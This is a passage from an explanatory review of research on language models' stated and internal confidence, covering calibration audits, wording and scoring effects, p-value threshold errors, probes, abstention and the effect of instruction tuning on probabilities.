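Dai and Wang attribute the clustering to some numbers being so common in training text that a model tends to write them however it assesses the answer. To test this, they examined token probabilities in Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B. On the 0 to 100 scale, multiples of five accounted for 92% and 94% of the probability among the most likely tokens, respectively. On the 0 to 20 scale, these shares fell to 67% and 70%.

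The preference for round numbers exists before the model picks a token, but this does not show where the preference came from. A model that always writes the likeliest token will write round numbers whenever those are likeliest, so the close correlation the paper reports between what is likeliest and what the model writes is almost automatic. A direct test of the preference's origin would compare the ratings with how often each number occurs in the training text. Michael and colleagues suggest that models round because they imitate people, who also round their confidence to the nearest 5%.

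A preference for round numbers explains only part of the clustering in models' confidence ratings. There are 21 multiples of five from 0 to 100, and a model could use all of them. The preference doesn't explain why three values account for most ratings or why those values are so high.

The ratings also can't show whether a model had a finer estimate before it wrote them. Suppose a model writes 95 for two claim files. It may have estimated 91% for one and 98% for the other, then written the same familiar number for both, or it may never have distinguished the files. An audit would record the same two ratings in either case. A scale that elicits more distinct values wouldn't show which happened, because the additional values may be noise.

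### Hard questions and easy ones

Michael and colleagues audited 11 models on six sets of questions. The models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. The five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. The six chat models were DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

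Results varied widely between the tests in that average. On logic puzzles from a law school admission test, GPT-4o stated 86% confidence but got 36% right. On SAT reading questions, o3 stated 76% confidence and got 98% right.

Those tests differ in many ways besides difficulty, so the researchers built LifeEval, which varies difficulty within one kind of question. A typical item describes an American man aged 25. The model guesses his age at death and gives the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables supply the actual probability. LifeEval is unusual among audits because it compares each stated probability with a known probability, not just with a right or wrong answer.

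When a guess had to be within one year, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2%, but only 9.6% of guesses were correct. When it had to be within 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5%, and 92.0% were correct. Psychologists have long known this pattern in people as the hard-easy effect. The simplest explanation is that confidence is noisy and changes less with difficulty than accuracy does, so it is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. Subtracting nine points from every rating would therefore correct the overall average but worsen the underconfidence on easy questions.

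On LifeEval, the reasoning models' stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, compared with 0.48 for the chat models. Some of this advantage may come from memorization, since the life tables are public. A model judge found strong signs that DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had used specific figures from the tables in 71% of their responses. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was also well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.04, but the judge found such signs in only one of its responses. It gave multiples of five 90% of the time, so rounding alone did little to worsen its calibration.

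The largest gaps between stated confidence and accuracy come from small models on a hard test. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* tested five models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters (Llama-3.2-3B, Phi-4-mini, Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B), using several versions of each prompt. On MMLU-Pro, where questions have up to ten options, the models got 16% to 29% right, and their stated confidence exceeded their accuracy by 60 to 78 percentage points. Gemma-3-4B, the least accurate, stated about 94% confidence. All five models were still overconfident when asked for their confidence in a second way. On four easier tests, however, stated confidence was often about as well calibrated as token probabilities. The gap on MMLU-Pro is therefore a poor guide to larger models or easier questions.

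Sánchez's September 2026 audit covered six newer models: GPT-5.6-sol, Anthropic's Fable 5, GLM-5.3, Qwen3.8-Max, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Muse-Spark 1.2. The models searched a folder of synthetic financial documents and had to give an answer with a confidence from 0 to 100. When the folder held only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6-sol's stated confidence averaged 98.5%, but it was right 83% of the time. Fable 5's confidence better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. It was right on 95% of the 97 answers it rated 90 or higher, but on only 65% of the 20 it rated in the eighties.

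When irrelevant documents filled the folder, Fable 5 stated a confidence below 60 for six answers, and only one of them was right. These numbers are small, but they suggest that not all recent models cluster their confidence ratings heavily at the top of the scale.

### Sensitivity to wording and scoring

Confidence ratings also depend on how the auditor asks for them. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared ratings on a 0 to 100 scale with those from a second prompt format. The correlation was 0.126, far below the paper's minimum of 0.60 for a stable property of the model. This may be partly because the ratings cluster in a narrow range, where small random differences have more effect on the correlation.

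Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) report a more favorable result in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*. They asked models from two families 100 factual questions and found that stated confidence separated right from wrong answers very well, with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94. These estimates are rough because the models made nine and eight errors. Asking about the same answers again in equivalent words changed the ratings by 4 to 8 points on average and moved 4% to 9% of them across a cut-off of 80%. If an insurer automatically paid claims rated above 80%, the wording of its question would therefore determine whether some claims were paid automatically.

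Audits sometimes discard answers that express doubt. Michael and colleagues removed 54 responses in which models wrote phrases such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because they had no rule for scoring them. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Mistral-7B produced almost no readable confidence figures on three of the five tests under one version of the prompt. Averages from such audits cover only the answers that could be scored.

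Scoring errors can also exaggerate overconfidence, because a model looks overconfident when its confident, correct answer is marked wrong. Sánchez found that his automatic grader rejected some correct answers for their format, such as "$8.4M" in place of "$8.4 million". In the harder condition, 72% of the answers marked wrong had a stated confidence of at least 80, but the share fell to about 50% under a provisional rescoring. Cacioli, who measured confidence from token probabilities rather than from what models state, found that his scorer had missed 53% of one model's correct answers. After he fixed this, Mistral-7B fell from first to third of four models in how informative its confidence was.

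*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* describes an even larger error. Its scorer looked for the answer letter at the start of the response or of its last line, so measured accuracy on a science test fell to 10–20% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. A better search of the same responses raised it to 71–85%.

### Probability words

Models often express confidence in words such as "likely". In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to turn 11 such expressions into numbers. The models included three Claude 4.5 models, 11 OpenAI models from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.5, two Gemma 4 models, and small models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, but gave most of them somewhat higher numbers. The largest difference was for "possible", which models put at about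 51% and people at 37%.

The researchers also tested whether each model used the words consistently. They gave it a number from 0 to 100, asked for a matching word or phrase, and then asked in a separate query what number the word or phrase meant. A model that turns 65 into "likely" and "likely" into 75 has an error of 10.

Some error is inevitable if a model states only a few confidence values. If it uses k evenly spaced values on a scale from 0 to 100, each covers a band 100/k wide, and a random number in the band is on average a quarter of that width from the middle. The smallest possible average error is therefore 25/k. For example, a model that always answered 50 would have an average error of 25.

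| Model | Distinct numbers returned (k) | Smallest possible error (25/k) | Actual average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20 | 1.3 | 20.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 |

GPT-5.4 returned only nine distinct numbers but used them far more consistently than Gemma 4 8B used its 20. Mistral-7B's answers were statistically indistinguishable from chance. Counting distinct values, as many audits do, would therefore misrepresent how much the words convey.

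Uneven spacing of a model's values can also raise its error above 25/k, so Petridis and colleagues go too far in treating all of that excess as inconsistency. Suppose a model has nine expressions but uses "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" only for exactly 0, 50 and 100. The other six must cover all other probabilities, so the average error is about 4 even if the model is perfectly consistent. Uneven spacing could account for much of GPT-5.4's excess, but not for the errors of 15 or more.

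The test uses words in isolation, but in ordinary text a model's knowledge of the claim may also affect how it interprets them. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) asked 94 people and ten models how sure a speaker was of a statement. Seven of the models interpreted expressions of uncertainty much as people did, but their own knowledge of whether the statement was true influenced them far more than it did people.

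The paper illustrates the risk with two headlines that ChatGPT wrote in June 2024. Scientists in both source texts called a conclusion "probable", but ChatGPT turned only one of them into a verdict. It wrote that scientists "conclude" that human activity is the main driver of climate change. When the conclusion was that early vaccination raises the chance of autism, it wrote that a study "suggests" a "possible link".

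## Experiments that change the evidence in small steps

Another way to test a model is to keep the question fixed and change the evidence slightly. In the insurer's case, a researcher could submit the same claim file ten times, raising the December water bill by a few dollars each time. A model that tracks the evidence should become slightly less sure of a burst pipe with each increase. A model that doesn't might change its confidence sharply at a round figure, or not at all. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) pairs this test with the opposite check. A measurement should stay the same when someone only rewords or reorders the information, and change when someone omits part of it or contradicts it.

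A jump can be correct, because a model that may write only "yes" or "no" has to change its answer somewhere, ideally at a threshold that reflects how much each kind of error would harm the user. A test of verdicts therefore needs a question whose right answer stays the same from one step to the next.

### P-values on either side of a line

A p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were really no difference. By convention, researchers call a result "statistically significant" when the p-value is below 0.05, and some use 0.10. McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, tested whether models treat results just below and just above these thresholds as different in kind, using three questions that McShane and Gal had earlier put to academic researchers.

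The description question concerns cancer patients who kept diaries. Those who wrote about their blessings lived 8.2 months on average after diagnosis, and those who wrote about other people's misfortunes lived 7.5 months. The model must say whether the first group's average survival was longer, shorter or the same, or whether this "cannot be determined". "Longer" is right at any p-value, because 8.2 is more than 7.5. In one version, each option began with a reminder that it concerned only the people in the study.

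Both questions give the model the results of a trial in which 52% of patients recovered on Drug A and 44% on Drug B. The prediction question is whether a new patient is more likely to recover on Drug A. The recommendation question is which drug doctors should prescribe, with "no difference" as a third option.

McShane and colleagues used ten p-values for each question, including 0.049, 0.051, 0.099 and 0.101. In August and September 2024, they ran every combination 100 times on twelve versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They later added o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model.

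For the drug questions, it takes some arithmetic to see why a jump would be an error. The questions state that nobody has studied these drugs before, so suppose that every size of true difference was equally plausible beforehand (a flat prior). Let z be the observed difference divided by its standard error. The probability that Drug A is better is then Φ(z), the share of a standard normal curve that lies below z. The two-sided p-value is twice the share above z, or 2(1 − Φ(z)). Therefore

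P(Drug A is better) = 1 − p/2

| P-value | Probability that Drug A is better |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.5% |
| 0.049 | 97.55% |
| 0.051 | 97.45% |
| 0.099 | 95.05% |
| 0.101 | 94.95% |
| 0.26 | 87% |

Crossing the 0.05 threshold lowers the probability by a tenth of a percentage point. A flat prior is arguably too generous, since many new drugs differ little from old ones. A more cautious prior would lower all the figures in the table, but smoothly, with no jump at 0.05.

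A rule of recommending Drug A only when it is more than 97.5% likely to be better would produce a switch at p = 0.05. By the threshold formula given earlier, F/(F + M), that rule makes sense only if wrongly choosing Drug A is 39 times as bad as wrongly passing it over, and nothing in the question suggests such a difference. Requiring near certainty is somewhat easier to defend for the prediction question, where anyone who wants it before making a claim may prefer "cannot be determined". It can't justify a switch on the description question, because the p-value has no bearing on the answer.

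On the prediction question, all five ChatGPT versions chose Drug A less often just above 0.05 than just below it. The Gemini and Claude models did the same, except for Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest of the Claude models. On the recommendation question, ChatGPT 4o Mini, ChatGPT 4 Turbo, ChatGPT 4 and Claude 3 Haiku did well, but ChatGPT 4o's answers jumped at 0.10 and those of all three Gemini models jumped at 0.05. The answers from o3-mini jumped at 0.05 on both drug questions.

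With the reminder, every ChatGPT version except the oldest nearly always answered the description question correctly. Without it, ChatGPT 4o's answers changed abruptly at both thresholds, and Claude 3 Sonnet answered in 1,566 of 3,000 trials that the two groups had lived equally long. Newer and larger models were not reliably better.

McShane and colleagues also added warnings from a statement by the American Statistical Association, including its principle that conclusions should not depend only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. The warnings arguably made the problem worse, though the researchers had expected them to help. Claude 3 Haiku had handled the prediction question well without the warning, but its answers began to jump at 0.05 with it. The researchers suggest that mentioning p-values and thresholds may have led the models to give them more weight.

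The models' explanations also suggest a learned convention of treating 0.05 as a cutoff. ChatGPT 4o's explanation for one answer was that 0.049 is below 0.05, and for another that 0.051 is not enough evidence at the conventional level. Even when the prompt contained no p-value, its response raised the question of whether the difference was statistically significant. The academic researchers in the earlier studies made the same error, and models learn from text that such people write.

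This error can make compatible studies seem to conflict. In Kellogg Insight's *When AI Thinks Too Much Like a Human*, McShane gives the example of a study with a p-value of 0.005 and a replication with a p-value of 0.19, which are entirely compatible. If the two studies are equally precise, their results lie about 2.8 and 1.3 standard errors from zero. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 29% of the time.

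The prompts required the models to reply only with an option, so no reply could express a small change in confidence. The experiment therefore shows jumps in verdicts, which may or may not reflect jumps in a graded assessment. Repeating each question 100 times helps a little, because a small shift in the probability of an option should produce a small shift in how often it appears. This works less well for the Claude models, which ran at a temperature of 0.5. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token, and at 0.5 a 60–40 split between two options becomes 69–31.

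No one appears to have published a repeat of the test on newer models. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) gives related examples from AI agents that analyze data and answer on a scale from 0 (strong "no") to 100 (strong "yes"). One agent had to judge whether humans lose more teeth during life than other primates. None of its three comparisons was significant, and the one with the lowest p-value, 0.078, suggested that humans lose fewer. The agent answered 60. The paper also describes an agent that seemed to read high p-values as strong evidence, when they indicate weak evidence. A graded scale lets a model avoid an abrupt change in its answer at p = 0.05, but it does not stop the model from misreading the statistics.

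### One more sentence of evidence

When models can state a probability, their answers respond to single pieces of evidence. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gave models a photograph's caption, a statement about the scene, and an extra sentence that people had written to make the statement more or less likely. For example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but less so if there is a water-splashing festival nearby. The models gave a probability with and without the extra sentence, in separate conversations.

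Jhang tested 15 combinations of model and settings, including the recent GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 percentage points. However, two small models, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, repeated their first number after 16% to 29% of the new sentences, compared with 8% to 9% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

This happens partly because models give extreme answers, and a model that starts at 100% cannot go higher. Jhang therefore also asked for five estimates with weights and took the weighted average. For six of the configurations, the table shows the share of answers that were at most 5% or at least 95%, and the average movement in the right direction.

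| Model | Extreme answers, one estimate | Extreme answers, five estimates | Movement in points, one estimate | Movement in points, five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.6% | 4.3% | 18.6 | 10.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 42.0% | 4.9% | 20.0 | 6.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 14.4% | 4.2% | 17.6 | 15.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.2% | 14.4% | 25.3 | 22.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24.0% | 17.5% | 22.0 | 22.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (high effort) | 32.3% | 23.3% | 28.3 | 24.6 |

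Extreme answers became less common partly because an average of several different numbers rarely lands at the end of a scale. In the small models, the extra detail was also largely noise. When OLMo-2-7B gave five estimates, it almost never repeated its first number, but the share of answers that went down after sentences that should have raised the probability increased from 17% to 41%. The larger models kept most of their sensitivity to the evidence.

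Jhang also changed "Here is something else you learned" to "Someone said that". The change reduced the average movement by 2 to 9 points in 13 of the 15 configurations. A smaller movement is reasonable because hearsay is weaker evidence. But in the seven configurations for which Jhang gives details, more answers also moved the wrong way, which weaker evidence does not justify.

The sentences were labeled only for direction, so the study cannot show whether a 25-point movement is too large or too small. It does show that a model's stated probabilities can follow evidence, even though the audits found that they cluster on a few values.

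### Warnings of uncertainty in medical questions

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The experiment kept the facts in each question the same but added increasingly strong notes about uncertainty, from a remark that some clinical details might be incomplete to a warning that the information might be insufficient for a fully certain diagnosis.

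The models' confidence hardly changed. GPT-5's average confidence fell from 80.9% with no note to 79.8% with the strongest note, and GPT-4o's fell from 90.9% to 89.5%. GPT-4o-mini had the largest drop, about four percentage points. Tahermazandarani and colleagues conclude that the models fail to take uncertainty into account.

That conclusion is too strong. The notes removed nothing from the questions, and the paper's results show almost no change in accuracy, although its abstract reports a decline. GPT-5 got 82.8% right without a note and 83.6% with the strongest one. A little less confidence might have been reasonable if a model treated the note as true, but the exam question was complete, which was good reason to ignore the note. Lower confidence would also have made GPT-5's calibration worse, since its confidence was already slightly below its accuracy.

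In a second test, the researchers replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose this option only 19% of the time and GPT-4o 38%. However, GPT-5's average stated confidence fell about 12 points from its level on the original questions, to 69%, while GPT-4o's fell less than 5 points, to 86%. GPT-5's lower confidence thus reflected a problem that was mostly not visible in its choice of option.

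The wording of the replacement option may explain some of these low rates. If a model can identify the right answer and detect that it is missing, "insufficient information" is not quite true. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on difficult real cases from a medical journal. GPT-5.2 rejected the wrong options in about half the cases when it could choose "None of the Above", but in only 25% when the alternative was "I don't know" and 20% when it was "I need assistance".

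### Earlier verdicts in the same conversation

A company that uses a model judge may run many items through one conversation to save money. The earlier items are not evidence about the next one, so they should not affect the verdict on it. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested this with twelve models, which judged whether computer code was ready for use, whether a forum comment was appropriate and whether a meal was healthy. Each item appeared either alone or after 5 to 50 earlier questions and answers. These earlier answers were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. The models judged every item ten times in each condition.

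The earlier turns changed the most common answer in 15% of comparisons, and in 29% of those about code. Five turns had about as much effect as fifty. Answers shifted by an average of 13.5 percentage points on items where a model's answers were already mixed, and by 4.1 points on items where it had always given the same answer.

Temkit's evidence that earlier verdicts matter is sound, but they seem to have made the models more lenient, not shifted them toward "no" as Temkit describes. Under the paper's formula, the score is the change in how often a model gives the history's majority answer. It averaged −0.113 after histories full of "no", so "no" became about 11 points less common. After histories full of "yes", "yes" became about 5 points more common. Token probabilities are consistent with this reading. When GPT-4.1 Nano judged code without a history, its probability of "yes" averaged 0.13,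 and that probability rose after both kinds of history.

### Repeatability is not certainty

Temkit labeled 21 of the 63 test items ambiguous, meaning that either answer was defensible. Yet in 79% of the observations on these items, the model had given the same answer every time it was shown the item alone, compared with 86% for clearly good items and 98% for clearly bad ones. These are percentages of observations, not items, and an observation is one model's result on one item after one type and length of history.

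The study overstates this problem in two ways. Five outside raters judged the items independently and by majority vote reclassified ten of the ambiguous ones as "clear positive", so the models may have been right to answer those consistently. The analysis also excluded replies that could not be classified as "yes" or "no", such as those that began "This depends on". This removed 22% of Claude Opus 4.6's replies, including some of the answers that best expressed ambiguity.

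If a model's probability of writing "yes" were 0.65, it would give the same answer ten times in a row only about 1.3% of the time. When a model does give ten identical answers, the probability must usually have been much closer to 0 or 1. But repeating an answer is different from being certain about the question. An insurance adjuster who privately treats any leak of more than a week as "gradual" would also give the same answer ten times, even if half of the other adjusters disagreed.

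Repeatability means even less at a temperature of 0, because the model always writes the most likely token, whether its probability is 51% or 99%. *When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026) used this setting to test GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 on a table of genes from lung cancer research. The table gave each gene's difference in activity between two tissues and a p-value adjusted for the number of genes tested. In one task, the models were given 127 borderline genes and had to choose the 20 whose differences were most likely to be real.

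Each of the three models returned the same list in all ten of its runs. Gemini's list matched the reference list exactly, GPT-5.2's shared 5 of 20 genes with it, and Claude's shared none. Answers that are stable across runs can therefore differ completely between models. The low overlap doesn't show that GPT-5.2 was wrong, because the prompt asked for a balance of effect size and statistical evidence, while the reference ranked genes by adjusted p-value alone.

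A simpler task provides better evidence because it has one right answer. The models had to list every gene with an adjusted p-value above 0.05 and up to 0.10, of which there were 35. Riasat scored each list by the number of genes it shared with the reference, divided by the number of genes on either list. GPT-5.2 scored 0.47, Gemini 0.28 and Claude 0. Listing all 127 borderline genes would score 0.28, the same as Gemini. In a separate ranking task, Claude returned 20 gene names per run that were not in the table, which suggests that it failed to use the table rather than that it misjudged borderline evidence.

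Riasat also found that rewording the prompt changed Gemini's list of 20 genes almost completely, while Claude's stayed the same. But one wording asked for a balance of criteria and the other put effect size first. If these ranked the genes differently, the list should have changed, and Claude may have been wrong to give the same one.

### From test items to ordinary use

The p-value experiments use a cut-off that many textbooks and papers repeat. They are a good guide to how models handle other tasks with a familiar cut-off, but a poor guide to how models judge whether a nine-day leak was "sudden", which has no such cut-off. People who chat with a model also seldom require it to choose a single option, though software that sorts files often does.

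Temkit's histories were more lopsided than most real batches. In a more natural test, three models judged 21 items in one conversation, with their own earlier answers as the history. When the items were ordered from good to bad, the models answered "no" steadily more often. However, more of the later items deserved a "no", so the test cannot isolate the effect of the history.

Cut-offs can also magnify small errors when the model never sees a p-value. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) examined studies in which a model labels texts and a researcher runs a statistical test on the labels. When the p-value from the correct labels was close to 0.05, the risk of a false positive approached 70%. Near the cut-off, a few wrong labels are enough to move the p-value across it, and the researcher's rule then changes the conclusion from "not significant" to "significant".

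## Measurements inside the model before the verdict

When a model writes "yes" about the burst pipe, it may have computed an estimate of about 65% and lost that detail in answering, or it may never have computed anything finer than "yes". A better question can recover the estimate only if it exists inside the model. Researchers use token probabilities, repeated samples and probes to tell the two cases apart.

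### How the instruments work

To measure token probabilities, a researcher gives the model the claim file, stops it just before it answers, and reads the probability of each possible next token. The method assumes that the probability of writing "yes" rises and falls with the strength of the evidence. It works best when the answer must be one of a few fixed labels. *Out of the Black Box* (Chen, Didisheim and Somoza, 2026) points out that in free text a model may divide its probability between "rise" and "increase", and so look uncertain when it is only choosing between synonyms.

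Raw token probabilities are often too extreme, so researchers rescale them. For GPT-4o, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* divided the score behind each option by a constant, chosen so that confidence matched accuracy on 1,000 separate questions. The best constant was 4.1. With only two options, this amounts to

ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = ln(p / (1 − p)) / 4.1

where p is the raw probability and p′ the rescaled one. A raw 93% becomes 65%, and a raw 99% becomes 75%. The model supplies the order of the answers, but much of the calibration comes from the answer key.

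Token probabilities are least informative after a model has written out its reasoning. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on math problems. The answer's token probability was far worse calibrated than the model's stated confidence, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.68 to 0.75 compared with 0.15 to 0.36. This is likely because the prompt asked for step-by-step work, so the final answer mostly repeated a conclusion the model had already written.

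A researcher can measure the spread of repeated samples by asking the same question many times at a temperature above 0 and counting how often the answers agree. The method needs no access to the model's internals, and it can capture differences between whole lines of reasoning. It relies on the answers varying because the model is uncertain, but the variation also depends on the temperature. Small samples also give imprecise estimates. If the probability of "yes" is 0.65, ten samples will contain four to nine "yes" answers about 96% of the time.

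Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, had Gemma 3 4B answer 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. The model was right all ten times on 48% of them, never right on 36%, and in between on only 15%. This nearly all-or-nothing split does not rule out uncertainty, because ten wrong answers may be ten different guesses. Cacioli reports a near-perfect AUROC of 0.999 for the number of right answers, but counting them requires the answer key, which a user would not have.

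A linear probe is a simple classifier that works on a network's activations, the thousands of numbers it computes for each token at each layer. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), researchers recorded activations on 3,000 trivia questions, fitted one probe to predict whether the answer was right and another to predict the stated confidence, and tested each on questions that they had left out of the fitting. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formula for a correctness probe:

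P(right) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w holds one weight for each, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain useful information, but not that the model uses it. *Not One Belief* (2026) warns that a probe can also learn the task itself, such as which kinds of question are usually hard. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested for this and found that, early in a model's reasoning, activations added little to a baseline that included each question's difficulty. The activations could still separate two answers to the same question, which difficulty alone cannot do.

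### Confidence and the decision to abstain

*Causal Evidence*, by Kumaran and colleagues, tests whether a model's confidence affects what it does. In the first of four phases, GPT-4o had to answer 1,000 four-option factual questions, and it got 63.7% right. The researchers recorded its rescaled token probability for each answer. In a separate query, they showed the model its answer and asked it to choose one of the ten confidence phrases mentioned earlier.

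In the second phase, the same questions had a fifth option, to abstain, which GPT-4o chose 56.6% of the time. Its confidence in the first phase predicted these choices much better than the difficulty, topic or wording of the question did. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at 77% confidence. On the fitted curve, the abstention rate falls gradually from about 73% at 57% confidence to about 27% at 97% confidence. A choice among four options could not have predicted this pattern by itself, so the model must have computed something more finely graded than that choice.

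The abstentions were not very useful, though, since accuracy on the remaining questions rose only to 69.1%. If GPT-4o's preferred answers stayed the same, it would have answered about 60% of the declined questions correctly. Its token confidence had an AUROC of 0.90, so answering only the 43% of questions with the highest confidence should have brought accuracy above 90%, assuming the scores were roughly normally distributed. The prompt may partly explain the poor result, because it warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

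The third phase used activation steering, which changes a model's activations while it runs. The researchers averaged Gemma 3 27B's activations over 25 correct answers with high confidence and subtracted the average over 25 with low confidence. They then added this difference to the model's activations on new questions, or subtracted it from them. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when pushed hardest toward low confidence and 7.0% of the time when pushed hardest toward high confidence.

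This shows that activations along that direction affect the decision. The evidence that the direction represents confidence is weaker, because the researchers ranked answers by the gap between the probability of the best option and the probability of abstaining. They attribute 67% of the steering effect to a shift in confidence, which they measured by the change in the same gap. But Gemma always picked the most likely option, so the gap almost determines whether it abstains, and the 67% figure provides little evidence about the mechanism.

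In the fourth phase, the prompt told the models to abstain when their confidence was below a stated threshold. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it was too cautious. With a threshold of 46%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was 80%. Gemma hardly reacted to the original wording, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%.

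The stated confidence phrases also helped predict abstention in all four models tested, even after the researchers accounted for token confidence. The two measures correlated at only 0.3 to 0.4, so neither fully captures what drives the decision. A probe on Gemma's activations just before its answer explained 58% of the variance in token confidence and 39% of the variance in stated confidence. But the activations predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of only 0.59. Gemma thus had a graded state that was much more closely related to its confidence than to whether its answer was correct.

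### Information missing from the stated number

Cacioli's study of Gemma 3 4B compared several signals on 1,000 trivia questions. Stated confidence was almost always near the maximum and had an AUROC of 0.554, barely better than chance. The entropy of the first token, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over candidate tokens, reached 0.701. Probes scored between 0.619 and 0.837, depending on the layer and token.

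The probes had an advantage because Cacioli fitted them to 2,000 answers marked right or wrong. Fitting helps a probe find a useful pattern in the activations, but the probes couldn't have predicted results on new questions if the activations had contained no such pattern. Token entropy also predicted correctness better than the stated number, without being fitted to marked answers.

In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026), token probabilities explained a median of only 6% of the variation in the confidence that seven small models stated. The figure is low partly because the stated confidence hardly varied. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* found the worst overconfidence where small models spread their first-token probability over several options but still stated high confidence. In those cases, the stated number did not reflect the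 uncertainty present when the model chose its answer.

Miao and Ungar offer an explanation for this loss. They fitted one probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it stated when asked to rate itself without answering. On new questions, the probes for Qwen2.5-7B explained 55% of the variance in accuracy and 85% of the variance in stated confidence. The two sets of weights pointed in nearly perpendicular directions, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information it needs but doesn't use it when stating its confidence.

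The probe results support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular. Two probes can also have perpendicular weights and still make similar predictions, because activations are correlated. When Miao and Ungar compared average activations for high and low confidence with those for high and low accuracy, the similarity reached 0.26, so confidence and accuracy were not entirely separate.

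That similarity fell to −0.63 when a single prompt asked the model to rate its confidence and solve the problem. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination", but they recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The request for a solution may change the activations, but the result does not show that working through a problem changes them.

A model's activations can also reveal effects of evidence that its written reasoning omits. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, whose authors include employees of the model's developer, studied an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events. The researchers removed articles from the prompt and measured how much the forecast changed. The size of the change correlated at 0.57 with the change in readings from probes of the model's activations, but at only 0.22 with the change in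 its written reasoning.

### Token confidence in financial news

Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 100,000 news items as positive or negative for a company's share price, then compared its answers with the share's movement that day. They measured confidence as the distance of the token probability from 0.5. The top fifth of answers by confidence were right 64.7% of the time, compared with about 51% for the bottom fifth.

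They then simulated trading on overnight news. The table gives the average annual return above a risk-free investment and the Sharpe ratio, which divides that return by its volatility.

| Predictions used | Annual excess return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All | 40% | 4.24 |
| High token confidence | 50% | 5.15 |
| Low token confidence | −10% (not distinguishable from zero) | −0.39 |

Selecting predictions by stated confidence did not raise the return and significantly lowered the Sharpe ratio. Stated confidence and token confidence ranked predictions fairly similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.74, so the advantage of token confidence came from the cases where they differed. Token confidence also rose when the prompt included a statement that analysts agreed about the news, and fell when it included a statement that they disagreed. Adding words such as "certainty" or "doubt" at random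 had no effect.

Another of their arguments against stated confidence is weaker, because confidence in an answer should depend on the answer. When GPT-4o classified the same item several times, it stated a confidence about 0.03 higher after "positive" than after "negative", and Chen and colleagues call this a bias because the news had not changed. But a model that assigns "positive" a 70% probability should state 70% after writing "positive" and 30% after "negative". If "positive" was usually the more likely label, the gap may even have been too small.

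### How instruction tuning polarizes answers

There is also evidence that the degree can disappear before the model writes anything. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) asked 17 models whether people in US census data earned more than $50,000, given ten facts about each person, such as age and occupation. These facts don't determine a person's income, so an accurate model should often give middling probabilities.

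The researchers compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with instruction-tuned versions, which were further trained to follow instructions. The base models' token probabilities clustered around 0.5, while the tuned models' probabilities were often near 0 or 1. Llama 3 70B was underconfident by 7 percentage points on average before instruction tuning and overconfident by 22 points after it. Its AUROC was 0.86 both times, so tuning made the probabilities more extreme without changing how well they ranked people.

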